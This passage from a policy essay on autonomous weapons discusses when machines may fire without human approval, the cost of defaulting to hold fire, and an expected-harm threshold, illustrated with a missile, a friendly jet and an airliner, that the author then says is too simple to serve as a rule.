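It would help to limit the exception to cases where something already in flight will hit before a person can decide. A missile that will hit a ship in 16 seconds leaves hardly any time to consult someone. A mobile launcher that may drive away in ten minutes can also seem time-critical, but there is plenty of time for a human decision, and waiting may mean losing the chance to strike it. ARI's exclusion for incoming munitions is close to this test, but its broad waiver for commanders could extend the exception to the launcher.

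### The danger of holding fire

Many safeguards stop a weapon when it is uncertain or when nobody has given permission. That default can be fatal for a ship under attack, as it was for the USS *Stark*. Devitt argues that commanders must take responsibility for inaction as well as action, and should decide in advance what a system will not do. In one example, an autonomous vessel passes a stranded boat with citizens aboard. Helping them could reveal the vessel's position, so the commander has to choose beforehand whether the vessel should stop.

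The right default depends on how likely the threat is and what each error would cost. If *p* is the probability that an object is hostile, firing causes less expected harm when

*p × harm from a missed threat > (1 − p) × harm from a wrong shot*

Suppose a missile would kill 40 sailors, and *p* is the probability that an approaching object is a missile. If the object could otherwise only be a friendly jet with two people aboard, firing causes fewer expected deaths than holding fire when *p* is above about 5 per cent. If it could otherwise only be an airliner with 150 people aboard, *p* must be above about 79 per cent. The same gun therefore needs different limits near an airport and in empty ocean.

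The calculation is too simple to serve as a rule. It treats sailors and civilians alike, although the law of war protects civilians from attack, and it leaves out the risk that a wrong shot starts a war. A commander who followed the 5 per cent threshold would fire on many friendly jets over a long campaign, and pilots would soon refuse to fly nearby. But setting the gun to hold fire whenever the target is uncertain also requires a judgment about these risks. Somebody has to make that judgment before the missile appears, even if they decide to leave the gun switched off.
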